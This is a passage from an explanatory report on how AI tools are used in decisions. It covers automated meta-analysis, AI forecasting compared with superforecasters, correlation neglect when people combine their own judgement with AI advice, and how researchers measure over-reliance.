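AutoSynthesis's pooled effect was 0.143 standard deviations in favour of language models, with an interval of 0.059 to 0.226, while the experts had found 0.020. Taherinezhad and colleagues call this close agreement because the gap of 0.123 is within a tolerance of 0.20 that earlier researchers had used for repeated analyses. That seems generous, since the experts' figure is near zero and lies outside AutoSynthesis's interval. Someone deciding whether to worry about AI persuasion could draw different conclusions from the two estimates. Taherinezhad and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in which studies each analysis included, and errors in selecting studies are hard to spot in a finished report.

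### From a pooled result to one patient

A relative risk of 1.5 doesn't give a patient's risk until someone supplies a baseline, the risk without the drug:

risk with the drug = baseline × relative risk.

With a baseline of 2%, the estimate is 2% × 1.5 = 3%. Multiplying both ends of the interval by 2% gives a range of 2.2% to 4.0%. The table shows how the answer changes if the baseline is wrong, or if researchers ran two more trials and never published them. Each unpublished trial has 1,000 patients per group, and the calculation re-estimates τ².

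| What is different | Relative risk | Risk with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 (1.1 to 2.0) | 3.0% (2.2% to 4.0%) |
| The patient's true baseline is 0.5% | 1.5 (1.1 to 2.0) | 0.75% (0.55% to 1.0%) |
| The patient's true baseline is 6% | 1.5 (1.1 to 2.0) | 9.0% (6.6% to 12%) |
| Both unpublished trials had 20 bleeds in each group | 1.3 (1.1 to 1.7) | 2.7% (2.1% to 3.4%) |
| Both had 14 bleeds with the drug and 20 without | 1.2 (0.9 to 1.7) | 2.4% (1.7% to 3.4%) |

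A wrong baseline causes the largest error here. The interval of 2.2% to 4.0% covers only the uncertainty in the relative risk, so it contains neither 0.75% nor 9%. Trials often exclude frail patients and people with other illnesses, so the baseline risk of trial participants may be far from that of the patient being assessed. A local record of similar patients who didn't take the drug is usually a better source, provided it measures the same outcome over the same length of time.

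The unpublished trials shift the estimate less, but they could still change the decision. If the doctor would choose another drug at a 2.5% risk of bleeding, the estimate from the published trials favors the other drug, but the estimate in the last row of the table does not. Trials that find nothing interesting are less likely to reach a journal, so the published ones tend to exaggerate effects. Missing studies would be less of a problem if they went missing at random.

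Analysts look for signs of this by comparing small trials with large ones. Chance produces a striking effect more often in a small trial than in a large one, so if only the striking small trials are published, the small trials in a review will show bigger effects. The three invented trials show this pattern, but it can also have other causes, such as small trials enrolling sicker patients, and three trials are far too few to tell. AutoSynthesis runs several of these checks automatically. In the persuasion example, both it and the experts found that the smaller studies differed from the larger ones, but no such check can recover the results of unpublished studies.

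Multiplying by 1.5 also assumes that the drug raises everyone's risk in the same proportion. The interval of 1.1 to 2.0 describes the average effect across settings like those in the trials. A rough interval for the true effect in one new hospital must also allow for τ², which widens it to about 1.0 to 2.2. Even that is too narrow, because three trials are too few to estimate τ² well.

Another possible mistake is to treat an odds ratio, which many meta-analyses report instead of a relative risk, as if it were a relative risk. This makes little difference when the baseline risk is 2%, because a ratio of 1.5 of either kind gives about 3%. When the baseline is 40%, a relative risk of 1.5 gives 60%, but an odds ratio of 1.5 gives 50%.

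Reviewers summarize many of these doubts in a grade. Under the GRADE system, as MetaRigor applies it, evidence starts at "high" certainty and can drop to "moderate", "low" or "very low". Reviewers lower the grade for risk of bias in the trials, inconsistent results, patients or outcomes that don't match the question, imprecise estimates, and signs of unpublished studies. MetaRigor's judgements on these individual points matched those of human graders 80% of the time, compared with 62% for Codex. It also identified 69% of the cases that humans had rated at high risk of bias, compared with 31% for Codex. When Xie and colleagues let the language model apply rules that a program had been enforcing, MetaRigor identified only 15%. A "3%" looks the same on a screen whether the certainty of its evidence is high or very low, unless the designers show the grade next to it.

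### Forecasting events that have no past cases

In early 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. There is no trial or table of closely comparable companies from which to estimate the probability. Since 2024, Metaculus has run tournaments in which language models answer questions like this one.

Metaculus's own entries use the simplest form of the method. A program gathers news on the question and gives the language model a summary, along with the exact conditions under which the answer will count as yes. The model then writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no, one way it could be yes, and finally a probability. Metaculus instructs it to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

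Stronger systems do more research and combine more forecasts. The startup Cassi AI breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for each, and filters the results for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce a final number. Nobody has fitted this number to a set of outcomes the way the PSA's developers fitted theirs. The only way to find out whether such numbers are accurate is to collect many forecasts, wait for the outcomes, and score them.

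AI forecasts are usually compared with those of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 several AI systems were about level with them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Half of the questions in ForecastBench, the institute's continuing test, come from data series such as share prices. The other half come from prediction markets and similar platforms, where people bet on or estimate the chance of an event. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

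"Parity" here means that the Forecasting Research Institute couldn't show a difference, which is weaker than showing equal accuracy. For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, so a gap at least as large as the one observed would be common if the two were equally accurate. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison needs a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The institute acknowledged that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

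Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having ten professional forecasters, its "Pros", answer some of the same questions as the AI systems in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the Pros beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap small enough that it could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The gap was 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

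Compared individually, four of the ten Pros beat every AI system in the summer, down from nine of the ten in the spring. Combining AI forecasts helps only if the systems are good, since a team of all 274 systems trailed the Pros by 12.08 points. A person who consults one ordinary AI system therefore shouldn't expect the accuracy of the top team.

Other contests have had similar results. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks the best language models are now close to the best human forecasters, having written a year earlier that they couldn't compete. On 20 August, AI systems were in first, fourth and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest then still under way. De Neufville works with a company that builds such systems and so has an interest in the answer, as do the critics.

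### Are the questions representative, and do the models just copy?

The fullest case against the ForecastBench finding is *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. The company objects that the 2024 forecasts came from individuals who worked largely alone and rarely updated, whereas its own forecasters discuss questions in teams and revise their answers, which earlier experiments found to be more accurate. It also objects to the questions, which included market questions on whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate records can settle both, while the company's clients ask about new kinds of political crisis for which there is little data.

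The objection about old human forecasts is now much weaker, because the Metaculus Pros made theirs this year. Good Judgment cites Metaculus as showing the Pros ahead "by a large margin", but that was no longer true in either 2026 season. The objection about the questions is harder to answer, because Metaculus's tournament questions range from elections to space but all resolve within a few months. Nobody has published a comparable test on the questions that governments and companies ask in private.

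Good Judgment also suspects that some models just repeat market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due, and the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, calculated the score from submitting that price unchanged. ForecastBench's index is based on the Brier score, with 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 for answering 50% every time.

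| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The institute's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The institute's baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, median forecast | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. None did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests, since a few of so many entries will look good by luck. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and each would pass if it were the only entry tested.

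These results support part of the objection, since most AI entries would have done better by copying the market prices more closely. But the superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned them in their reasoning, so the prices don't explain why Cassi did as well as the superforecasters. A forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying either, because two good forecasters with the same news will often agree. The institute replied to Dominus that entrants with search tools can look up current prices anyway, so it scores them against the market price on the day the forecast is due and gives credit only for improving on that price.

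The 51.5 may be the more important figure for a decision-maker, because most questions that matter to one hospital or ministry have no market price. Without one, the baseline models did hardly better than answering 50% every time. Those models had no search tools, so the figure understates how well a system like Cassi's would do. The Metaculus tournaments are better evidence on this point because Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the AI systems. For some questions, though, a system could still find a betting price elsewhere.

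A forecast that copies a market price can still be useful. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that, across about a million resolved questions, forecasts on four platforms generally matched how often events happened, with systematic bias in some high-stakes areas. But an analyst who sees a market price of 30% and then a model's forecast of 32% may think that two independent sources agree, when the model got most of its answer from the market.

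Someone choosing between two policies also needs to know what would happen under each, which a forecast of what will happen doesn't quite provide. The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions of this kind, about a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) described the state of the field in November. Even if they improve, a correct conditional forecast may not show what causes what. Suppose a model correctly forecasts that the economy is more likely to be weak if the opposition wins an election. The reason may be that a weak economy helps the opposition win, in which case the forecast isn't a reason to vote against the opposition. The institute is now testing models on a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

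Some subjects may also be unusually hard to forecast. Alexander notes that leading forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems, by the end of that year, and it did. One such event proves little, since things with a 5% chance do happen, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest poor calibration.

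### What a reader can check

A reader who has the papers can check much of an automated meta-analysis. MetaRigor links each number to a passage, and AutoSynthesis records why it included or excluded each study. The in-hospital deaths from the stroke trial would also have linked to a real passage in the right paper, so the reader still has to compare the outcome, group and time point with those in the protocol. It also helps to ask where the baseline came from and whether it suits the patient. Public registers list many trials from the time they begin, so a reader can look for finished trials that were never published, but usually can't learn their results.

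The reader of a single-event forecast can open the sources, check their dates, and confirm that the forecast is about the event that matters. For example, "files for a listing by 15 March" is a different event from "lists its shares this year". Another quick test is to ask the model for the chance that the event won't happen, since the two answers should add up to 100%.

One outcome can't show whether a forecast was good, so the reader needs a long record of the model's forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated model gives each of 100 events a 20% chance, anywhere from 12 to 28 of them could easily happen, so 100 such forecasts are too few to distinguish a true rate of 20% from one of 25%. Most users will never collect that many on their own kind of question. They have to rely on the model's record on elections, car deliveries and share prices, and assume that it applies to their question.

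## What do these systems assume about the people who use them?

For a more accurate model to lead reliably to better decisions, five things have to be true of the person who uses it:

1. She combines the estimate with her own information as Bayes' rule prescribes.
2. She knows which evidence the model has already counted.
3. The advice changes what she believes and nothing else.
4. She wants what the model predicts.
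5. She goes on behaving as she did when researchers tested the system, even after an update.

Nobody meets all five perfectly. What matters is how far people fall short and how much worse their decisions are as a result.

### Combining the estimate with what the user knows

Under Bayes' rule, a doctor should multiply the odds of disease she would give without the model by the strength of the model's evidence. That strength is how many times as often the model produces its output for patients with the disease as for patients without it. If she did this correctly, seeing the output would never make her decisions worse on average. A worthless output would have a strength of 1 and leave her odds unchanged.

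In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how close radiologists come to this. They recruited 227 professionals, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 that was trained on 224,316 X-rays and gives a probability for each of several abnormalities.

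Each radiologist worked under four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and all three together. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI didn't use the history, so radiologists who saw it had information the AI lacked. In two of the experiment's three versions, 68 radiologists assessed the same patients both with and without the AI, which showed how each radiologist's assessment of the same X-ray changed.

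Most of these diagnoses have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with five experienced chest radiologists. They counted an abnormality as present if the five gave it an average probability above 50%. A mistake the experts shared would be treated as correct, although several other ways of defining the correct answer gave similar results.

The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's would have reached 0.88. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought the radiologists' stated probabilities 4% closer to the experts' verdict. The AI's predictions brought no significant improvement on average, even though the radiologists took them into account, narrowing the gap between their answers and the AI's by 18%.

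This average combines gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a very low probability of an abnormality, and worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. The AI also made them worse on cases where, without it, they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source, using the formula

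stated odds = (strength of the AI's evidence)ᵇ × (radiologist's own odds)ᵈ.

Under Bayes' rule, b and d are both 1. The version that best fitted the answers had a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88. With b that low, evidence that should have multiplied a radiologist's odds by 10 multiplied them by only about 1.8.

Giving the AI too little weight can't explain why some radiologists' assessments got worse when they used it. A radiologist who under-reacts to the AI still moves her assessment in the right direction, just not far enough, so it ends up more accurate than before.

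### Knowing what the model has already counted

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is equally likely to have a disease or not, or odds of 1 to 1. A scan then shows a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. Her odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. She then consults a model that has used only the same scan, and it also gives 80%. She has learned nothing new about the patient. But if she treats the model's figure as a second piece of evidence of the same strength, she multiplies by 4 again and reaches 16 to 1, or 94%.

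This changes her decision if the treatment is so dangerous that it is justified only when the chance of disease is at least 90%. At that threshold, a needless treatment does nine times as much harm as a missed disease. If the true probability is 80%, the expected harm is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 from treating and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from waiting. Counting the shadow twice leads her to treat, which more than doubles the expected harm.

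If the model had used an unrelated blood test of the same strength, 94% would have been correct, and a doctor who stayed at 80% would have been wrong. The screen shows 80% in both cases, so to choose the right calculation, she has to know how much of the model's evidence she already has. A judge can look up the PSA's nine inputs and the points for each, but for a model made of hundreds of boosted trees, a list of inputs doesn't show how much each one contributed to this patient's score.

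People may fail to account for a system's inputs even when they know what those inputs are. Agarwal and colleagues told their radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray, and had them answer comprehension questions before they began. Yet the formula fitted best under the assumption that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading of the same image.

An invented case shows how this can push someone the wrong way. An abnormality is present in 10% of patients. A radiologist notices a faint shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance of an abnormality at 40%. The AI's estimate from the same image is 30%. She has already counted the shadow, so the AI's lower figure is, if anything, a reason to lower her estimate a little. But compared with the 10% base rate, 30% looks like evidence for an abnormality, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. With the weights that Agarwal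 and colleagues estimated, she would raise her estimate to about 50%.

In 22.5% of the radiologists' assessments, treating the two sources as independent would have moved the answer in the opposite direction from a correct update. In those cases, seeing the AI's prediction moved answers 0.042 further from the experts' verdict, compared with an average distance of 0.22. In another 25.1%, treating them as independent would have moved the answer in the right direction without overshooting, and seeing the prediction moved answers 0.095 closer to the verdict.

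Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when it is costly enough to make an informative model harmful. They imagine a large pool of clues about some unknown quantity, such as how far a disease has advanced. The person has some of the clues and the AI has some. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Each averages its own clues, and the person then combines the two averages as if no clue appeared in both. The effect of the AI on her accuracy is

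benefit = value of the AI's new information − cost of misusing it.

The first term is what a perfect user would gain. When the second term is larger, the person would have done better without the AI.

The table gives the average squared error for an overlap of 0.7, calculated from the formulas that Amin and colleagues derive. Precision is 1 divided by the variance of a source's errors, so a higher number means a better source. The person's own clues have a precision of 1, and so does the general knowledge that she and the AI both start from.

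| AI's precision | AI alone | Person alone | Person who double-counts | Perfect user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.714 | 0.500 | 0.514 | 0.489 |
| 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.466 |
| 1.3 | 0.435 | 0.500 | 0.470 | 0.431 |

With even the weakest AI, a perfect user would cut the error by 0.011, from 0.500 to 0.489. But the real user double-counts the clues she shares with the AI, which adds 0.025 to the error, so she does worse than if she had never seen the AI's answer. At this overlap, the AI starts to help her once its precision passes 0.8. Above about 1.06, the AI alone makes smaller errors than she does with its help, because she still double-counts the shared clues. If she already has fewer than half of the AI's clues, an AI of any precision helps her.

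The person in the table gives the AI's answer full weight, but the radiologists gave it about a quarter of the weight it deserved. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), by the same group of researchers, adds this kind of distrust to a similar model for yes-or-no questions. It uses β for the weight that a person gives to the AI, where 1 is full weight. The paper shows that a weak AI can harm someone who ignores overlap only if the overlap is greater than 1 − β/2, which is 50% at full weight and about 86% at a weight of 0.285. Distrust therefore protects people who double-count, and a training course that persuaded them to trust a weak model more could make their decisions worse.

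The figure of 0.285 comes from real users in an experiment called ChatBench. Online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a language model, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. In the 2,199 pairs of answers that Kong and colleagues analysed, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. They could rule out that workers neglected overlap completely, but couldn't tell how much of it workers allowed for, because there was so little. They estimated the overlap at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama.

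The difference in overlap probably helps explain why AI helped these workers so much and the radiologists so little. A language model can supply a physics formula that a worker has never learned, whereas CheXpert and the radiologist used the same image. The workers also had more room to improve, as GPT-4o alone got 88.4% of its questions right. The two studies' results differ on whether people neglect overlap completely. A model of complete neglect fitted the radiologists' answers better than one of partial neglect, but it didn't fit the workers' answers. The tasks were different enough that both results could be right.

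### Advice that changes only beliefs

A judge could do all of this arithmetic correctly and still follow a recommendation she believes is wrong. Suppose a model recommends jailing a defendant, she releases him anyway, and he commits a crime. She may have to explain why she overruled the recommendation. She would have faced less trouble for releasing him if the model had recommended release.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this as an extra cost, Δ. The judge bears it only if she releases someone against a recommendation to jail and the release goes badly. Let C_FP be the cost of jailing a defendant who would have caused no trouble, and C_FN the cost of releasing one who does. When the model recommends jail, her threshold for jailing falls from C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) to

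C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN + Δ).

If C_FP and C_FN are both 1 and Δ is 2, the threshold drops from 50% to 25%. Suppose the judge thinks a defendant's risk is 35% after allowing for the recommendation. The expected loss to the public is 0.35 if she releases him and 0.65 if she jails him. But her own expected loss from releasing him is 0.35 × 3 = 1.05, so she jails him. What she learned about him in the courtroom doesn't affect the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none.

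The extra penalty could come from audits, the threat of a malpractice suit, or a tendency to feel a loss more keenly when following the advice would have avoided it. It is likely to push people towards caution, because nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released, and a doctor who orders an unnecessary test might annoy an insurer but is unlikely to be sued.

If the cost can't be removed, a designer can have the model recommend the cautious action less often, or have it give no advice in close cases. McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate the second remedy with a simple example. The judge and the model each have a separate signal between 0 and 1, and the probability of a bad outcome is the average of the two. Each kind of error costs 1, and any score above 50% works as a recommendation to jail. With a Δ of 2, their example gives these results:

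| What the judge sees | Wrong decisions per 10,000 defendants |
|---|---|
| No scores | 3,750 |
| Every score | 3,542 |
| Only scores below 40% or above 60% | 3,405 |
| Every score, but with no extra cost for overruling it | 3,333 |

A judge who feels pressure to follow the scores, and sees all of them, jails everyone above 50%, including people at 52% whom she has good reason to release. Hiding the close scores loses a little information, but it lets her rely on what she knows in the cases where the scores help least. For a judge who feels no such pressure, hiding them would only increase the number of wrong decisions, from 3,333 to 3,360. A court would therefore need to know that the pressure is real before withholding any scores.

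These figures illustrate the mechanism but don't measure Δ in any actual court. McLaughlin and Spiess do cite a study of bail decisions by Albright (2023), which found that recommendations change how judges weigh risks. The radiologists in the experiment faced no consequences for overruling the AI, because no patient's care depended on their answers. They gave the AI too little weight, but might not do so in a hospital where a lawyer could later ask why they had overruled it.

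### Wanting what the model predicts

A model predicts one recorded outcome, but the person using it usually cares about several things. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a banker who wants to avoid defaults but also keep good relations with clients.

Suppose refusing a customer who would have repaid costs a bank 1 unit of profit, and lending to one who defaults costs 9. The bank should refuse anyone with a risk of default above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. A long-standing customer has a risk of 12%, so the model recommends refusal. But wrongly refusing her would also lose the bank 1 unit of profit from her other accounts. That raises the cost of a wrong refusal to 2 and the threshold to 2 / (2 + 9), or about 18%, so the banker is right to lend. Somebody checking the bank's records would see only that the banker had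 overridden the model, and if the customer defaulted, the decision would look like a mistake.

It is harder to compare people with models when the people consider risks that the models don't predict. A New York judge who jails a man because she fears he will attack his wife may be breaking the state's rule that only the risk of missing court counts, but she hasn't necessarily misjudged his chance of turning up. A researcher who scores her only on missed hearings will record a prediction error.

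A person can also do the opposite and start to neglect whatever the model leaves out. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen (2021) showing that risk scores can make people too sensitive to risk at the expense of other considerations. For example, a judge might think less about a defendant's job and children once the file has a risk score of "5" in large type at the top.

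Rastogi and colleagues describe a further mismatch, in which the same word means one thing to the person and another in the model. The health system that used predicted medical costs to find patients in need had this problem. A doctor there could have combined the score with her own knowledge correctly if she understood it as a forecast of spending, but if she took it for a measure of illness, combining the two more carefully wouldn't have corrected her mistake.

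### Behaving the same way next year

Developers test a system on people who are new to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%.

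The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have had less time to question them, since each was reading nearly twice as many scans per month. Whatever the reason, a trial in the first months would have been a poor guide to how they used the flags in the second year. Patient mortality didn't change, which is reassuring, but it would miss many errors because most disagreements over a scan don't decide whether a patient lives. Averages also hide large differences between radiologists. Some rejected half of the AI's flags, while others accepted nearly all of them.

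An update to a model can disrupt the habits people use to catch its errors. Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases, and all 100 are patients who have had heart surgery. Doctors notice this, check those patients carefully, and catch 80 of the errors, which leaves 20 wrong decisions. A new version is wrong on only 60 cases, but they are scattered among other patients. The doctors keep checking the surgical patients and catch only 5 of the new errors. The model's accuracy has risen from 90% to 94%, but the accuracy of the decisions has fallen from 98% to 94.5%. Amin and colleagues cite research by Bansal and colleagues (2019), which found that updates that improve a model's predictions can make the person and model perform worse together by increasing over-reliance.

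Updates can also change which evidence a model uses. Amin and colleagues expect the overlap to stay roughly constant as an AI improves, provided that it keeps drawing on the same kinds of information. That condition fails if a hospital's model begins to use doctors' notes. A doctor may have been right for years to raise the estimate when a patient looked unusually tired, because the model didn't have that information. Once the model uses her note that a patient "looks exhausted", the same adjustment counts the tiredness twice. Being told that the model now uses notes would help her more than being told its new AUROC.

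### Why the model's own accuracy says so little

Even a perfect user gains only from what a model adds to her own knowledge, and testing the model alone can't measure that. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a model each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't, using unrelated evidence. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two raise it to 83%. If treatment requires a probability of at least 50%, neither flag alone would justify treating anyone, but requiring both would identify about half of the patients with the disease. A highly accurate model may still add almost nothing if it summarises an X-ray the doctor has already read.

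The decisions people make with a model can be less accurate than the model itself. On ChatBench, GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time and Llama 78.7%, while the workers who used them were right 85.1% and 79.5% of the time. This narrowed the difference between the two from nearly ten points to less than six. People using GPT-4o would have done better to copy its answers, while those using Llama did about as well as Llama alone. In the radiology experiment, a model that outperformed most of the participants did not improve their performance on average.

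Designers can reply that these assumptions are approximations, and that people without a model violate them too. Two doctors who have read the same scan may treat their agreement as independent confirmation, and the research on correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues cite includes studies of investors and voters who weren't using AI. Judges worried about their reputations before they were given risk scores. The fair comparison is between a person with the model and the same person without it. On ChatBench, that comparison strongly favoured having the model, even though the workers gave it only about a quarter of the weight they should have.

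This reply is right about the comparison, but it supports using a system only where someone has run that comparison with people involved. A designer also can't assume that correcting one mistake will help. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule for cases where the worker and the AI disagreed. The rule chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on that question. It raised accuracy by 2.6 points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama. The workers could read Llama's reasoning and judge whether it made sense, which the rule couldn't do.

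A designer can also change the model to suit its users. Amin and colleagues suggest training it to predict what people miss, even if that doesn't improve its own accuracy. In their formulas, an AI with a precision of 0.9 and an overlap of 70% reduces the error of a person who double-counts from 0.500 to 0.495. An AI with a precision of only 0.4 reduces it to 0.417 if all its clues are new to that person.

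## How is over-reliance measured?

Most researchers measure over-reliance with an experiment in which people answer each question twice, before and after seeing advice. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran a typical one with 348 online workers. In one task, participants read a short profile of a defendant in Florida and predicted whether that person would reoffend within two years. They rated their confidence, saw advice from one or more models with a brief explanation, and gave a final answer. Each model was right on exactly 70% of the test cases. Psychologists call this design a judge-advisor system, and they first used it to study advice from other people.

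Researchers ask for a first answer before showing the model's output because agreement alone doesn't show that a person relied on the model. If a doctor and a model both say "infection", the doctor may have followed the model or reached the same conclusion alone. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used this two-step design for at least part of the study. The drawback is that many people at work see the model's output together with the case, and committing to an answer first may change how they use the advice.

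### The main measures

When the answers are numbers, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = change from first to final answer / gap between first answer and advice.

A doctor who puts a risk at 20%, sees a model's estimate of 60% and settles on 30% has moved 10 of a possible 40 points, so the weight given to the model's advice is 0.25. The version of this measure in *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) ignores the direction of the change, so a doctor who moved away from the advice, to 10%, would also get 0.25. The weight also doesn't show whether the change improved the doctor's estimate.

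For yes-or-no answers, reliance can be measured by the switch rate, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the model's answer. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two more measures that take account of who was right. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Both are proportions from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

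Here is an invented example of one person answering 100 yes-or-no questions:

| First answer | Model's advice | Cases | What the person does | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps her answer | 60 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches in 15 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer in 4 | 4 |

She switches in 15 + 6 = 21 of the 30 disagreements, a switch rate of 0.70. Her relative AI reliance is 15/20 = 0.75 and her relative self-reliance is 4/10 = 0.40. The model's advice raised her accuracy from 70% on her first answers to 79% on her final ones. Copying the model every time would have given 80%, and choosing the right answer in every disagreement would have given 90%.

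The two relative measures are best read together. Someone who switched to the AI's answer at random in 70% of disagreements would, on average, score 0.70 on AI reliance and 0.30 on self-reliance. Random switching at any rate gives scores that add up to about 1. Her scores add up to 1.15, so she has some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not much.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants who saw the model's advice without an explanation had a relative self-reliance of 0.72, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But their relative AI reliance was only 0.30. The two scores add up to 1.02, which is about what people would get by keeping their first answer most of the time, whatever the advice, so the 0.72 may not show that they recognised wrong advice. Their accuracy fell slightly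 after they saw the advice, from 55.5% to 53.9%.

A measure that combines accepting correct advice with correcting wrong advice can improve even when over-reliance does not fall. If a model is usually right, people can raise their combined score just by following it more. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the share of cases in which people responded correctly to advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants corrected wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%).

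### One person, four over-reliance rates

Researchers don't agree on how to calculate an over-reliance rate. The person in the example could have any of these:

| What counts as over-reliance | Rate |
|---|---|
| Final answers that match wrong advice, out of all wrong advice | 16 of 20, or 80% |
| Right first answers given up for wrong advice, out of all right first answers that met wrong advice | 6 of 10, or 60% |
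| The same six cases, out of all disagreements | 6 of 30, or 20% |
| The same six cases, out of all cases | 6 of 100, or 6% |

The 80% figure includes the ten cases in which she and the model made the same mistake, although the model didn't change her answer in any of them. About half of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also judge only the final answer. The other three rates leave those ten cases out, so they can miss harm caused by the model's agreement. For example, a doctor who is unsure of a wrong diagnosis might have ordered another test if the model hadn't agreed with her.

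The relative measures also depend on few cases. Her self-reliance of 0.40 comes from ten cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.74. The problem gets worse as models improve, because a model that is right 95% of the time gives wrong advice less than once in 16 questions on average. Researchers therefore often include extra questions that the model gets wrong. Schemmer and colleagues' model was 86% accurate, but they picked 16 reviews on which it was right only half the time. This gave them enough wrong advice to study, but participants were in effect using a much less accurate model.

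All of these measures except the weight of advice and the switch rate need a correct answer to compare with. When a question of value has no correct answer, researchers can only measure how far people move towards the advice.

### Good advice that turns out wrong

*A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) gives the usual rule for interpreting these experiments, which is that a person who follows incorrect advice is over-relying. Under that rule, a person also over-relies by following good advice that happens to fail, such as the advice to wait in the cases of the four patients with infections whose risk Model B put at 5%.

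Suppose nothing in the 30 disagreements shows whether the person or the model is right. The model is right in 20 of them, so her best policy is to follow it every time, which makes her 80% accurate. Her relative self-reliance would then be 0, the worst possible score, and a researcher would record ten cases of over-reliance even though she made no mistake in using the model.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that judging by outcome can also lead to contradictory conclusions about how much someone should rely on a model. The person in the example did worse than the model alone, which suggests that she should follow it more. But she lost six right answers by following wrong advice and five by rejecting right advice, which suggests the opposite.

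### Comparison with a rational user

Guo and colleagues compare the real person with an imaginary rational user who has the same information. In each case, this user chooses between the person's first answer and the model's advice, knowing how often each is right in cases that look like this one. She doesn't know the outcome, so she isn't penalized for following good advice that turns out to be wrong.

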